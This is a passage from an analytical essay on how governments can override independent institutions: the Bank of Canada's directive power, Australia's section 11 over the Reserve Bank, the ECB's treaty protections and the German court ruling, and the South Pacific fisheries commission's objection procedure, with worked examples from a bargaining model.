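It is also unclear whether Coyne's policy was wrong. Siklos reconstructed the output figures officials would have seen at the time and estimated how the Bank's interest rate responded to inflation and to the gap between actual and sustainable output. He concludes that policy was too tight for about two quarters, after which the Bank quickly reversed course. But many of his estimates are imprecise. One, based on data from late 1959, implies a normal interest rate of 11% after inflation, while the median across all his datasets is a little over 4%. Borrowing a verdict from the Scottish courts, he calls the case against Coyne "not proven". If an economist with decades of hindsight could not settle the matter, a minister in 1961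 had little chance. A procedure for such disputes therefore has to determine who decides and who takes the blame, because it can't be relied on to find out who is right.

### Rasminsky's terms and section 14

Louis Rasminsky, the government's choice to succeed Coyne, would accept the post only if the government clarified who had ultimate responsibility for monetary policy, according to Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl (2025), in *Don’t Take It for Granted*. He wanted the law to let the government direct the Bank, ideally with an expectation that a Governor who disagreed would resign. Coyne had held much the same view, saying that "the government must be supreme in all fields of economic policy" and that a Governor who could not in good conscience carry out its wishes had a duty to resign.

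A royal commission, the Porter Commission, then examined the relationship between the government and the Bank. Parliament added the power of direction in 1967 but left out any duty to resign.

Section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) requires the finance minister and the Governor to consult regularly on monetary policy and its relation to general economic policy, which Coyne and Fleming never did. If they still disagree, the minister may give the Governor a written directive, after consulting the Governor again and obtaining the cabinet's approval through the Governor in Council. The directive must be "in specific terms and applicable for a specified period", and the Bank must comply. The government must publish it immediately in the *Canada Gazette*, the official journal, and lay it before Parliament within 15 days, or within the first 15 sitting days if Parliament is not sitting.

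Because a directive must be in specific terms, a minister can't order the Bank to "support growth" and later dispute what that meant. An order to cut the rate to 3% until 30 June would qualify, and anyone could check whether the Bank had obeyed. But the Act sets no maximum period for a directive. Parliament doesn't vote on it either, whereas a British order lapses unless both Houses approve it. Kronick and colleagues write that the government would also have to publish its reasons, but section 14 requires publication of only the directive.

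### Why a Governor would be expected to resign

Parliament left the duty to resign out of the Act, but Kronick and colleagues report an understanding that the Governor would resign immediately if issued a directive. The Governor serves a seven-year term "during good behaviour", and disagreeing with a minister does not breach that condition. A Governor could therefore lawfully comply with the directive and stay in office.

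A Governor who stayed after a directive would be in an awkward position. A directive comes only after consultation has failed, so the public would know that the Governor thinks the new policy is a mistake. The Governor would then have to carry out that policy and explain it to investors, who could no longer tell whether the Bank's statements reflected its own judgement. Resigning avoids this. It also makes issuing a directive harder for the government, which would have to defend the policy while looking for someone willing to run the Bank.

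One weakness of the convention is that a government could try to remove a Governor by issuing a directive on a fairly minor point and waiting for the resignation. This would bypass the protection of the seven-year term and be quicker than the bill of 1961. The publicity would deter most ministers, but a Governor who suspected this motive might do better to comply and stay.

### How an unused power can change decisions

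Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model shows how a government's power to overrule its central bank can go unused. The government chooses an inflation-averse central banker to keep expected inflation low, but after a large shock that banker would do too little to protect output. The government can then overrule the bank, but it faces a penalty for doing so, which could represent public embarrassment or a loss of investors' confidence. The bank sets policy first and knows how large the penalty is.

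In a simplified version, suppose that the government wants an interest rate of 4% and the bank sets a higher one. Let x be the gap in percentage points. Tolerating the gap costs the government x². Overruling the bank closes the gap but costs 9. The government therefore overrules the bank only if

x² > 9, or x > 3

Suppose the government wants a rate of 4%. A bank that wants 6% can set it, because the gap of 2 points gives the government a loss of only 4, which is too small to justify an override. The bank can also set 7%, since the government would still gain nothing by overriding it. But at 8%, the gap of 4 points would give the government a loss of 16, and it would impose 4%. A bank that wants 8% therefore sets 7%, because it prefers 7% to 4%.

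| Rate the bank wants | Gap from the government's 4% | Government's loss if it tolerates that gap | Rate the bank sets | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2 | 4 | 6% | 0 |
| 7% | 3 | 9 | 7% | 0 |
| 8% | 4 | 16 | 7% | 1 |
| 10% | 6 | 36 | 7% | 3 |

In general, if the bank wants a gap of d and an override carries a penalty of c, the concession is d − √c, or zero if that is negative. Outsiders see no override in any of these cases. The bank that wanted 10% has given up half of the gap, but the public sees only a rate of 7% and a government that appears to respect the bank's independence.

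An expected resignation raises the government's cost of overriding the bank. If that cost rises by 7, from 9 to 16, the bank can maintain a gap of 4 and set the 8% it wants. With a cost of zero, the bank would have no independence, and with an infinite cost, it could ignore the government even after a disastrous shock. Lohmann finds that a cost between these extremes is best, because the bank then acts independently in ordinary times but gives way to the government in exceptional ones.

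Real central bankers can only guess how much an override would harm the government, and this may make them concede more. Suppose the bank wants 8% and thinks the harm is equally likely to be 4 or 16. The bank's loss is the square of the rate's distance from 8%. If it sets 8%, it loses nothing when the harm is 16, but when the harm is 4 the government imposes 4% and the bank loses 16. Its average loss is 8. At 6%, the government wouldn't override in either case and the bank would lose only 4, so the bank concedes two points. If it had known that the harm was 10, the average of the two, it would have conceded only about 0.8 points. A Governor who would also lose the job after an override has even more reason to concede. So a government may get more influence from a vaguely understood power than from a clear one.

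### Proposals to change the directive

Kronick and colleagues considered four options for section 14 ahead of the 2026 renewal of the agreement between the government and the Bank of Canada, which sets a 2% inflation target within a band of 1% to 3%. Leaving the section unchanged would keep a remedy if the Bank persistently failed, but a government could also issue a directive to serve its own short-term interests. If the section were repealed, ministers could only remove the Governor for lack of good behaviour, a slow process that the Governor could challenge in court.

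Another option would allow a directive only if inflation had missed the target for a consistent period and the Governor's written explanation had not satisfied the government. This would combine an explanation duty like the Bank of England's with an override, and it would stop a minister from overruling a Bank that was on target. One obstacle is that the target is not in the Act, so Parliament would have to put it there. A long run of energy shocks could also keep inflation above the target through no fault of the Bank, making the power available just when the public was angriest about interest rates. Meanwhile, a Bank that hit the target by causing needless unemployment would be safe from a directive.

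They prefer requiring the minister to present the directive as a motion in Parliament before issuing it. The opposition could then attack it in the House of Commons, and investors could react before it took effect. In Lohmann's terms, this raises the cost of an override. The requirement would also slow the government down in a financial crisis, when a few days may matter, and they acknowledge that it would need a rule for when Parliament is not sitting.

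A stricter override procedure doesn't stop politicians from pressuring the Bank informally, without using section 14. In September 2023 the finance minister and three provincial premiers commented publicly on the Bank's decision to hold its rate at 5%.

### What evidence could show an effect

A government may never have used its override power because the power's existence made the central bank give way in serious disputes, because there were no serious disputes, or because the power is so damaging to use that everyone ignores it. The absence of directives is not evidence for any one of these explanations over the others, since all three predict it.

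Better evidence would show what the bank would have done without the override power. Researchers could compare the rates that its staff recommended with the rates it chose, especially after meetings with the minister. They could also estimate the bank's usual response to inflation and output, as Siklos did for the 1950s, and look for departures from it. Lohmann's model predicts that the bank will follow its usual rule when the disagreement is small and move towards the government only when the disagreement is large, whereas a bank that simply obeyed the government would move towards it every time.

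Comparing the Bank of Canada's record before and after the 1967 reform, which introduced the directive power, would provide almost no evidence of the power's effect. Canada had returned to a fixed exchange rate in 1962 and kept it until 1970, so the Bank had little independent policy in the years around the change.

Kronick and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Sami Alpanda and Adam Honig that ranks central banks by how far monetary policy departs from what one would expect around elections and budgets. Canada ranks near the middle, though higher than in rankings based on law alone. This gives no sign of unusual political influence from year to year, but it doesn't test the case that interests Lohmann, a rare and large disagreement.

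After Canada adopted inflation targeting in the early 1990s, Governor John Crow got into a dispute with the incoming finance minister, Paul Martin, but it never became another Coyne affair. Siklos attributes this largely to the clearer law. His explanation is plausible, though the memory of 1961 may also have made both men more cautious.

The remaining evidence is testimony from people who worked under such a power. Australia collected a good deal of it when its government tried to abolish the country's override power.

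### Australia's section 11

In the 1930s Australia had no procedure for resolving disputes between the government and its central bank. Treasurer Ted Theodore, the finance minister, wanted to expand government spending, but the chair of the Commonwealth Bank, then the central bank, refused to lend the money. The government had no recourse, as a witness noted in *Views on the bill*, the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's 2024 report on the proposed reforms.

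The *Reserve Bank Act 1959*, in the Federal Register of Legislation's 2025 compilation, sets out the present procedure in section 11:

1. The government and a board of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) disagree about whether the board's policy is the best one for Australians. They must first try to settle the matter between themselves.
2. If they fail, the board must immediately give the Treasurer a statement on the matter.
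3. The Treasurer may make a recommendation to the Governor-General. Acting on ministers' advice, the Governor-General may then determine the RBA's policy by order.
4. The Treasurer tells the board what the policy is and that the government accepts responsibility for it.
5. The board must put the policy into effect, and keep it in effect for as long as the order requires.
6. Within 15 sitting days, the Treasurer must lay before each House of Parliament the order, a statement by the government and the board's own statement.

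Unlike Canada's section 14, Australia's section 11 guarantees that Parliament would receive the RBA board's objections alongside the government's case. The government must also expressly accept responsibility, so a Treasurer who ordered a rate cut could hardly blame the RBA for any inflation that followed.

In other respects the Australian power is looser. An order needs no end date, while a Canadian directive must have one. The only deadline section 11 sets for publication is 15 sitting days, which can stretch over months if Parliament is in recess. The section does not mention the inflation target of 2% to 3%. It requires only that the government disagree with the board about what is best for Australians, a condition the government can always meet.

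Official opinion long favoured keeping the power. In 1981 a committee of inquiry under Sir Keith Campbell rejected full independence for the RBA as "the substitution of bureaucratic for political discretion". In 1996 the incoming government and Governor said in a joint statement that the procedures were politically demanding and that this reinforced the Bank's independence. In 2024 the *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*, published by the Parliament of Australia, included both passages and opposed repealing the power.

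### The 2023 review's case for repeal

In July 2022 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, announced the first wide-ranging review of the RBA since the 1990s. Carolyn Wilkins, a former Canadian central banker, chaired it, and the other members were Gordon de Brouwer and the economist Renée Fry-McKibbin. Their report, *An RBA fit for the future* (2023), made 51 recommendations, and the first group included repealing the override.

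The panel argued that no government had used the power and that keeping it risked one using it, or threatening to, in a way that undermined monetary policy. According to the Senate committee's *Introduction* to its inquiry, the report added that countries whose governments had intervened in monetary policy had suffered higher inflation and poorer economic results. This is good evidence against frequent intervention, but much weaker evidence against a power that had gone unused for more than 60 years, during which Australia had also brought inflation under control.

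Override powers are normal among the countries whose institutions most resemble Australia's. New Zealand's law lets ministers override the central bank's objective, and Britain and Canada have powers over policy itself. De Brouwer and Treasury officials nonetheless told senators that comparable countries had no such power, and Luke Yeaman of the Treasury named Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States and the European Union.

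The reviewers had a better argument about who should hold the power. Section 11 lets ministers act without a vote in Parliament. After repeal, Parliament could still overrule the RBA by passing a law, and de Brouwer said he would "vehemently object" to any attempt to take that right away. He thought it was unhealthy to always set the government directly against the central bank.

The proposal's origin weakened support for it. When Senator Nick McKim of the Greens said that none of the review's 78 published submissions had asked for repeal, de Brouwer replied that the idea "arose in the conversations that we had as a panel". The *Australian Greens' Dissenting Report* treats this as proof that technocrats were helping other technocrats. The panel was entitled to its own ideas, but it had not tested this one on the people who had worked with the power.

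### The evidence of former governors and treasurers

Several of those people spoke at the Senate hearing on 22 February 2024. Ian Macfarlane, Governor from 1996 to 2006, called repealing section 11 "a big mistake". He thought it would be valuable once or twice a century, when the government and the RBA had an irreconcilable difference. He also disputed the argument that the section didn't matter because nobody had used it. Senior RBA officials had talked about it a lot, he said, and it was "definitely on people's minds".

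This is some of the most direct evidence that an unused override can have an effect, and it comes from a witness with no obvious reason to exaggerate a government's power over his old institution. It does not show that the power changed an interest rate, because Macfarlane gave no example of a decision that would otherwise have gone differently. He said that section 11 had protected the RBA from governments trying to influence its monthly decisions, because a minister who wanted a different rate had a formal and very public way to get it. That fits the first half of Lohmann's model, in which the bank follows its own judgement as long as the disagreement is small.

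Bernie Fraser, Governor from 1989 to 1996, called section 11 a "safety valve", as Johnston reports in *Former governors want power to overrule RBA to stay*. In a written submission quoted in Banking Day's *Fraser on RBA independence*, he argued that a government may reasonably challenge decisions that are seriously inconsistent with the RBA's charter, and he valued the RBA's right of reply. He expected that if Parliament removed the procedure, something less favourable to the RBA would replace it "sooner or later".

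Peter Costello, Treasurer from 1996 to 2007, had considered repealing section 11 while in office and decided against it. Nobody at international meetings had ever told him that the section made the RBA less independent. He saw the question as one of parliamentary sovereignty and said that Parliament would give up the power only if it didn't trust itself. This was his weakest argument, because the power belongs to ministers and the reviewers wanted to leave the matter to Parliament.

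Costello and Macfarlane were more persuasive about what would happen in a crisis. They said that without section 11, a government would rush a new law through Parliament, and that the law might lack the existing safeguards. Canada's one-sentence bill of 1961 is a fair example of what they feared. But the Senate stopped that bill, so having to pass a law can also protect a central bank. Under section 11, an Australian government could act without winning a vote in either chamber.

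Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, argued that if ministers had no open way to overrule the RBA, they might privately pressure board members instead. His colleague Grudnoff (2024), in *RBA Reform Bill*, also called repeal an error. The institute's submission stressed that under section 11, voters would know whom to blame for a policy the government had imposed.

The current Governor, Michele Bullock, said she was "agnostic" and did not think section 11 affected how the board worked. Her evidence is hard to reconcile with Macfarlane's. The power may have mattered more in his day, when the RBA's independence was newer, or he may have been describing conversations that had little influence on votes. The reviewers agreed that the RBA was already independent with section 11 in force, so it was hard to say what repeal would improve.

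### The settlement of November 2024

The committee's Labor majority recommended in March 2024 that the Senate pass the bill. It accepted assurances from the reviewers and the Treasury that repeal would reinforce the RBA's independence. But the Coalition and Greens senators wanted to keep section 11. The Coalition saw it as a safeguard for a rare crisis, while the Greens saw it as a way to protect renters and people with mortgages from high interest rates.

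Chalmers first sought a compromise with the Coalition. According to an open letter by the Australian Citizens Party, a small party that campaigned against the change, he wrote to the Coalition's Treasury spokesman, Angus Taylor, proposing a "public interest" requirement so that a Treasurer could use the power only in extreme circumstances. The Coalition eventually refused to support the bill because it feared that Labor would fill the new interest-rate board with Labor appointees.

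Labor then reached a deal with the Greens, and Parliament passed the bill in late November. In *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light*, Johnston reports that the government agreed to keep the "emergency power" to overrule interest-rate decisions. Earlier in the talks, the Greens had also called on the Treasurer to use the power to force a rate cut, but Labor refused. This lends some support to the reviewers' warning, because the power's existence allowed a party whose votes the government needed to demand its use. It also shows that a government can refuse such a demand even when it needs the votes.

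The emergency limit did not become law. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024*, which received assent on 29 November, repealed the first subsection of section 11 and moved its contents, a duty to keep the government informed, into a new section 11A. It left the rest of section 11, including the override, in place. The compiled Act of 1 March 2025, the day the reforms took effect, does not require an emergency, extreme circumstances or a separate public-interest test for the Treasurer to use the override. That compilation was still the latest version on the Federal Register of Legislation in December 2025. "Emergency power" therefore describes how politicians expect a Treasurer to use section 11, and a court could not enforce that expectation.

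The reforms also created a Monetary Policy Board whose members have "complete discretion" and are not subject to direction from anyone, including the government. But this protection applies "subject to this Act", which includes section 11, so the government can still replace the policy the members vote for.

So a Treasurer who wanted cheaper mortgages before an election could override the board without an economic crisis. The public would see the rate cut at once, and the political damage might well be enough to deter the Treasurer. But only days on which Parliament sits count towards the deadline for publishing the board's statement. If the Treasurer gave the order shortly before Parliament stopped sitting for the campaign, the law would not require the government to publish the board's objections until after the election.

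## Two treaty bodies: the European Central Bank and the South Pacific fisheries commission

A national parliament can always change the law that governs its central bank, even where ministers have no override like Canada's or Australia's. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro, is instead governed by treaties among states. A government that dislikes an ECB decision cannot lawfully escape it. The South Pacific fisheries commission is also governed by a treaty, but its member states make the decisions and scientists only advise. A member can exempt itself from a decision if it gives reasons and adopts an equivalent measure.

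### Why no government can overrule the ECB

Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the ECB to seek or take instructions from EU institutions, national governments or anyone else. It also commits governments not to try to influence the bank. A minister who issued a Canadian-style directive would therefore breach the treaty, and so would the bank if it obeyed. Ministers may set general orientations for exchange-rate policy towards other currencies, but these must not prejudice price stability.

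The ECB also sets its own numerical target. The treaty makes price stability the bank's primary objective but doesn't define it. The Governing Council does, and its members are the bank's six-member Executive Board and the heads of the euro countries' central banks. In 1998 it chose inflation below 2%, and in 2003 "below, but close to, 2%". Since July 2021 the target has been 2% over the medium term, and the Council considers inflation above or below that equally undesirable. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, the bank has instrument independence and a good deal of goal independence. No minister can loosen the target because the bank has no remit from a minister.

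A body that defines its own target also defines the standard for judging it. The ECB began the review that led to its 2021 definition in January 2020, when inflation was too low, although the timing of the adoption looks convenient because inflation rose above 2% that same month.

To repeal Article 130, all 27 EU states, including the six that don't use the euro, would have to ratify a treaty change, so one refusal would block it. The drafters made this so hard because someone would have to hold the power to override the ECB. If one government held it, that government would set mortgage rates in 20 other countries. If all of them held it jointly, they would have to agree within days in a crisis. The drawback is that no elected body could quickly correct an ECB that was persistently wrong.

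Politicians also cannot dismiss the people who miss the target. Executive Board members serve a single eight-year term. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them, and only if the Governing Council or the Executive Board asks it to. The grounds are serious misconduct or no longer meeting the conditions for the job.

### Explaining the inflation of 2021 to 2023

The ECB must still explain itself. Article 284 of the treaty requires it to send an annual report to the European Parliament, among others. The bank's President presents the report, and the Parliament may debate it. The Parliament's economic committee also questions the President about four times a year, in hearings known as the Monetary Dialogue. Members of the Parliament can send written questions too, and the bank publishes its replies.

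All of this happens on a fixed schedule, whether or not the ECB misses its target. Inflation in the euro area passed 3% in September 2021, peaked at 10.6% in October 2022 and fell below 3% only in October 2023. Under the Bank of England's open-letter rule, the ECB would have owed nine letters. Its President, Christine Lagarde, appeared before the committee about as many times, so the Parliament had enough opportunities to question her. But unlike the Governor in his letters, she had no fixed list of points to cover.

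The hearings did put the bank's reasoning on the record at the time, including its mistakes. In November 2021 Lagarde told the committee that tightening policy then would do more harm than good, because she expected the pressure from energy prices and supply bottlenecks to fade. The following month the bank's staff forecast inflation of 3.2% for 2022, but it turned out to be 8.4%. The bank first raised rates in July 2022, ten months after inflation had passed 3%, and by September 2023 it had raised them by 4.5 percentage points. In November 2022 Lagarde told the committee she would be surprised if inflation had peaked, but it had peaked the month before.

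The bank's staff published an analysis of their forecast errors in 2022 and attributed most of them to energy prices. This is a fair defence of the forecast but a weaker one of the delay, since inflation was already 5% at the end of 2021. Members of the Parliament could press Lagarde on the delay, but they could not question her colleagues about their individual votes, as British MPs can with their own central bank's rate-setters, because the ECB publishes accounts of its meetings without revealing how each member voted. The votes are kept secret because a governor whose vote was public might face pressure at home to vote for the national interest.

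No one faced any further consequences. The Parliament can't change the target, reject a rate decision or remove the President, and it has only a consultative role in appointments. The Monetary Dialogue is a weak form of accountability by Bovens's definition, with embarrassment as its main penalty.

### A national court demands reasons

The most forceful demand for an explanation came from outside this system, from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, and concerned the ECB's response to an earlier miss. In January 2015 prices in the euro area were 0.6% lower than a year before. That March the ECB and the national central banks began buying government bonds on a large scale to push inflation back up, and by late 2019 they had bought about €2.1 trillion of them. A group of German citizens complained to the court that the German government and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament,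 had failed to act against the programme.

The German judges referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in December 2018. On 5 May 2020, they refused by seven votes to one to follow that ruling. They called the EU court's review of proportionality incomprehensible and held that both that court and the ECB had exceeded their powers.

Proportionality is a legal test that compares what a measure achieves with the harm it does. The ECB had explained how buying bonds would raise inflation, but in the judges' view it had not shown that it weighed this against the effects on public debt, savers, pensions, property prices and firms that survive only on cheap credit. The judges objected to the missing reasons, much as critics of the Bank of England's letters object that they leave out the trade-off. They did not find that the purchases were in fact disproportionate,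 and they rejected the claim that the programme illegally financed governments.

The court had no authority over the ECB, so it addressed its orders to German institutions. It told the government and the Bundestag to work towards a proper assessment by the ECB. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part in the programme after three months unless the Governing Council adopted a new decision showing that it was proportionate. The Bundesbank carried out roughly a quarter of the national central banks' purchases.

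The ECB would not answer to a national court, because the treaties place it under the EU's own court and make it accountable to the European Parliament. But it found a way to supply the reasons without doing so:

1. The Governing Council discussed the benefits and side effects of its bond purchases at its meeting of 3 and 4 June 2020, and published an account on 25 June.
2. It let the Bundesbank pass documents, some of them unpublished, to the German government and through it to the Bundestag.
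3. On 2 July the Bundestag voted, on a motion from the governing parties, the Greens and the Free Democrats, that the ECB had met the court's requirements.

The Bundesbank stayed in the programme. Some of the complainants argued that this was not enough and asked the court to enforce its judgment, but the court dismissed their applications in spring 2021.

The European Commission, which enforces EU law, responded to the judgment in June 2021 by opening infringement proceedings against Germany for breaching the principle that EU law takes precedence over national law. It closed the case that December, after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law and the authority of the Court of Justice and promised to use all means at its disposal to avoid a repeat. That promise is weaker than it sounds, because a government can't control how independent judges rule.

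### A needed check or a threat to common rules?

Supporters of the judgment could point out that within two months a national parliament had received unpublished ECB documents, and that the purchases never stopped. When the ECB revised its strategy in 2021, it added an assessment of proportionality and side effects to its account of how it makes decisions. It might have done this anyway, but the judgment gave it a strong reason to. The EU's court had checked only for manifest error, a lenient test that few expert bodies fail.

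The danger lies in the number of countries that could make the same demand. The euro had 19 members in 2020. If each country's highest court had even a 2% chance of rejecting a given ECB decision, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would reject it is

1 − 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 32%

The courts might also make conflicting demands. German judges worried about savers, while judges in a country with high unemployment might object that the bank had bought too few bonds. Poland's prime minister praised the German judgment as one of the most important in the EU's history, and in October 2021 Poland's constitutional tribunal ruled that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution. The Polish government was already in a dispute with the EU over judicial independence, so the German judgment was probably a convenient example rather than a cause of the Polish ruling.

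The demand for reasons did little harm and some good. The sanction attached to it did the damage, because a court that can withdraw a quarter of the system in three months has something close to a veto. The episode ended well because the Bundestag wanted it to. The Bundestag accepted the explanation a week after the ECB published its account, a short time to examine a €2.1 trillion programme. If it had refused, nobody could have settled the dispute, because the German court had already rejected the ruling of the only court with authority over the ECB.

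### Objecting to a catch limit

The states that fish the South Pacific agreed in advance on a procedure for such disputes. Their convention, in force since August 2012, created the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO). Its Scientific Committee estimates the size of fish stocks and recommends how much fleets can safely catch. The committee publishes its reports, which must set out any differing views among its members. A commission of member states then sets the catch limit and divides it into national quotas. If the commission can't reach consensus, it can decide by a three-quarters majority of the votes cast for or against.

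Several older fisheries treaties let a member opt out of a decision just by objecting. Article 17 of the South Pacific convention is stricter. A state must explain its objection in detail, and it may object only on the grounds that the decision "unjustifiably discriminates in form or in fact" against it or conflicts with the convention or the international law of the sea. Economic hardship and disagreement with the scientists are not valid grounds. When it objects, the state must also adopt an alternative measure that is equivalent in effect to the decision and starts on the same date. Until a panel has ruled, the state is not bound by the parts of the decision it objected to.

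The table gives the latest day for each step, counted from the day the commission's secretariat notifies members of the decision.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 60 | The state objects, gives its reasons and alternative measure, and names a panel member |
| 70 | The commission's chair names a second panel member |
| 80 | The two sides agree on a third, who chairs the panel and can't be a national of the objecting state |
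| 90 | The panel is in place, and the decision binds all other members |
| 120 | The panel holds a hearing, at which any member can speak |
| 135 | The panel issues its findings |
| 180 | A state whose objection has failed applies the decision or starts formal dispute settlement |

If the two sides can't agree on the third member, the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague normally chooses one. The objecting state pays 70% of the panel's costs and the organisation pays the rest. This split discourages frivolous objections but is a greater burden for poor countries.

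If the panel finds discrimination and considers the state's alternative to be equivalent, the alternative binds that state in place of the decision. If the alternative is not equivalent, the panel recommends one that is, and the state has 60 days to adopt it or start dispute settlement. The state can also ask for an extraordinary meeting of the commission, which may revise the decision. If the panel finds a breach of the convention or of international law, the commission must meet to reconsider the decision.

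A state that starts dispute settlement is not bound by the commission's decision or the panel's recommendation until those proceedings end in a ruling. Because quotas last a year, the state could fish for the whole season before losing its case.

SPRFMO's web page *Article 17* lists three objections, all about jack mackerel, which lives in the high seas and in the coastal waters of Chile, Peru and Ecuador. The table gives quantities in tonnes, and its two approximate figures are Russia's percentage shares multiplied by the overall limit for 2023.

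| | Russia, 2013 | Ecuador, 2018 | Russia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding catch limit for all members | 360,000 | 517,582 | 981,833 |
| Quota the commission gave | 0 | 1,377 | about 32,650 |
| Quota the state claimed | 19,944 | 6,500 | about 35,450 |
| Unjustifiable discrimination? | Yes | No | Yes, in the procedure |
| Breach of the convention? | No | No | No |
| Panel's recommended measure | Fish only if others leave part of the limit unused | None | 33,974 |

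### Russia's missing quota in 2013

By 2010 the stock of jack mackerel had fallen to about 11% of its unfished size, according to the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013), the ruling in the first case. At its first meeting, in early 2013, the commission therefore set a limit of 360,000 tonnes and divided it among countries in proportion to their 2010 catches.

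Russia had reported catching 41,315 tonnes that year, all from one ship, the *Lafayette*. French inspectors who boarded it in Tahiti in January 2010 found no fishing gear, and the French authorities concluded that it was a former oil tanker converted to process fish. Peru's records showed that Peruvian boats had transferred 31,275 tonnes to it in 2010. The organisation's secretariat could not verify Russia's figure, the commission left it out, and Russia's quota came to zero.

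Russia objected on 19 April and set its own limit of 19,944 tonnes. This was 5.54% of 360,000 tonnes, the share that its reported catch would have given it. The limit was hard to defend because three-quarters of that catch had come from Peruvian boats. The panel could not establish the origin of the other 10,040 tonnes, which would have given Russia a limit of about 5,000 tonnes under the same formula.

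The panel still found unjustifiable discrimination. It accepted that the commission could use 2010 as its base year and that the zero allocation was an "unplanned consequence" of leaving out doubtful data. But nobody had given a convincing reason why a country with a long history in the fishery should get nothing while others, including some newcomers, gained from its exclusion.

The panel found it harder to settle on a remedy. New Zealand argued that any quota for Russia would either raise the total catch limit or cut another member's share, so it could not be equivalent to the original decision. The panel did not accept that this ruled out a remedy, but it agreed that a substitute should respect both the limit and the other quotas. It therefore recommended that Russia let its ships fish only if the total catch looked likely to fall short of 360,000 tonnes, and stop them when the catch reached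 that figure.

Russia confirmed in writing that it would follow the recommendation (SPRFMO's *Russian Federation accepts Recommendations* (2013)). It had won the argument but gained very little, as reported catches that year came to 353,123 tonnes, leaving at most 6,877 tonnes under the limit. *Implementing Article 28 of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement*, an academic article on the case, judges the review positive overall but warns that a strict reading of equivalence can leave the objecting state with a substitute measure just as unacceptable as the original. Russia's acceptance shows that the procedure can still work when this happens, though a state that depended on the fishery might have been less willing to accept the result.

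### Ecuador's single ship in 2018

Ecuador's 2018 quota of 1,377 tonnes was too small to use. It told the panel that one fishing vessel needed 6,500 tonnes a year to cover its costs. Ecuador had transferred its whole quota to Chile every year since 2015. The commission had fixed each country's percentage of the catch for 2018 to 2021 at a meeting in January 2017, which Ecuador missed because of the effects of an earthquake in 2016.

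Ecuador argued that the commission had looked only at past catches and that this penalised developing countries that had never had the money for a high-seas fleet. The SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2018) rejected this argument because Ecuador had received a quota despite having no history of high-seas catches, so other criteria must have counted. The convention lists the criteria without ranking them. The panel concluded that the commission has a wide margin of discretion and that a state needs compelling evidence to show that the commission exceeded it.

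On discrimination, the panel noted that many members with larger quotas were also developing countries, and that the commission had considered Ecuador's requests even though they arrived late. But it said that a continued failure to raise Ecuador's quota over a longer period might amount to discrimination.

Ecuador claimed that at the expected growth of about 17% a year, its quota would take some 25 years to reach 6,500 tonnes. That is true only if the quota grows by the same tonnage each year. If growth compounds at 17%, it would take about ten years.

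Ecuador's alternative measure also failed. It would have taken the extra fish from a "reserve" of 58,418 tonnes, the difference between the binding limit and the recommended limit for the whole stock. The panel found that the commission had set this amount aside for catches in the coastal waters of Peru and Ecuador, which the binding limit did not cover, so using it on the high seas risked raising the total catch.

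The panel went beyond its ruling and suggested ways to help, such as giving countries with tiny quotas first refusal when others transfer theirs. Ecuador gained more from later negotiations than from the panel. In 2020 the commission agreed a new share for Ecuador that also covered Ecuadorian waters, and by 2022 this share was worth 11,374 tonnes. Ecuador then transferred nearly all of it to others and caught five tonnes, according to the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023). Ecuador's plan for a fleet may have been sincere in 2018, but the outcome supports the other members' caution.

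### Russia's second objection in 2023

By 2023 the stock had recovered, and the commission was dividing a growing catch. It raised Chile's share from 64.6% to 66.4%, gave three newcomers 1,100 tonnes each, and cut everyone else's percentage by about 7.9%. Russia's share fell from 3.28% to 3.02%, although its tonnage rose. The commission intended the new percentages to last ten years and adopted them by 13 votes to 3, with China, Peru and Russia voting against. China and Russia objected, but China withdrew its objection in June, before the hearing.

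The panel dismissed Russia's main argument, that the commission can't reduce a member's share without its consent, because requiring consent would make any change impossible. It found no breach of the convention. But it could not determine whether the equal cut discriminated in substance, because the commission had not explained why it treated countries with active fleets the same as countries that transferred their quotas away. The German judges had made much the same complaint about the ECB. Article 17 requires detailed reasons from the objecting state but not from the commission.

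The panel found that the procedure had discriminated against Russia. The commission had spent five days negotiating shares meant to last ten years, and the panel knew of no preparatory talks. Only six members had caught significant amounts since 2017, and three of those six had voted against the decision. Most of the members who outvoted them had no quota or did not fish the quota they had.

As a remedy, the panel gave Russia 15% more than its 2022 quota, because scientists had recommended a 15% increase for the whole stock. This came to 33,974 tonnes, close to halfway between the commission's figure and Russia's. The remedy went further than the 2013 panel's because the quota did not depend on others leaving fish uncaught. The SPRFMO Review Panel thought there was little risk of exceeding the total catch limit, partly because Russia had often left some of its quota unused. That reasoning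 works for one small objector, but the risk would have been greater if every member that lost share had received the same increase.

### When the limit itself is missed

Members can object only to decisions, so the procedure does not apply when fleets catch too much. In 2022 the members had agreed that the catch from the whole stock should not exceed 900,000 tonnes. It reached 959,028, or 6.6% more. Fleets in the area covered by the binding limit stayed within it, catching 799,425 tonnes against a limit of 817,943. The excess came from outside that area, where boats caught 159,603 tonnes, almost twice the 82,057 set aside. Some members complained that Peru's catches had pushed the total over the limit for the fourth year running. But Peru had not agreed to apply the limit in its own waters, where the figure was only a recommendation.

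The commission also departed from its scientists' advice the next year. They recommended a precautionary increase of 15%, to 1,035,000 tonnes, but the commission chose 20%, or 1,080,000. This was defensible, because the scientists projected a more than 98% chance of a healthy stock in 2028 with either increase. But a member that thought 20% was reckless could have objected only by showing that the higher limit discriminated against it or broke the law.

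## How the US government intervened in AI releases in 2026

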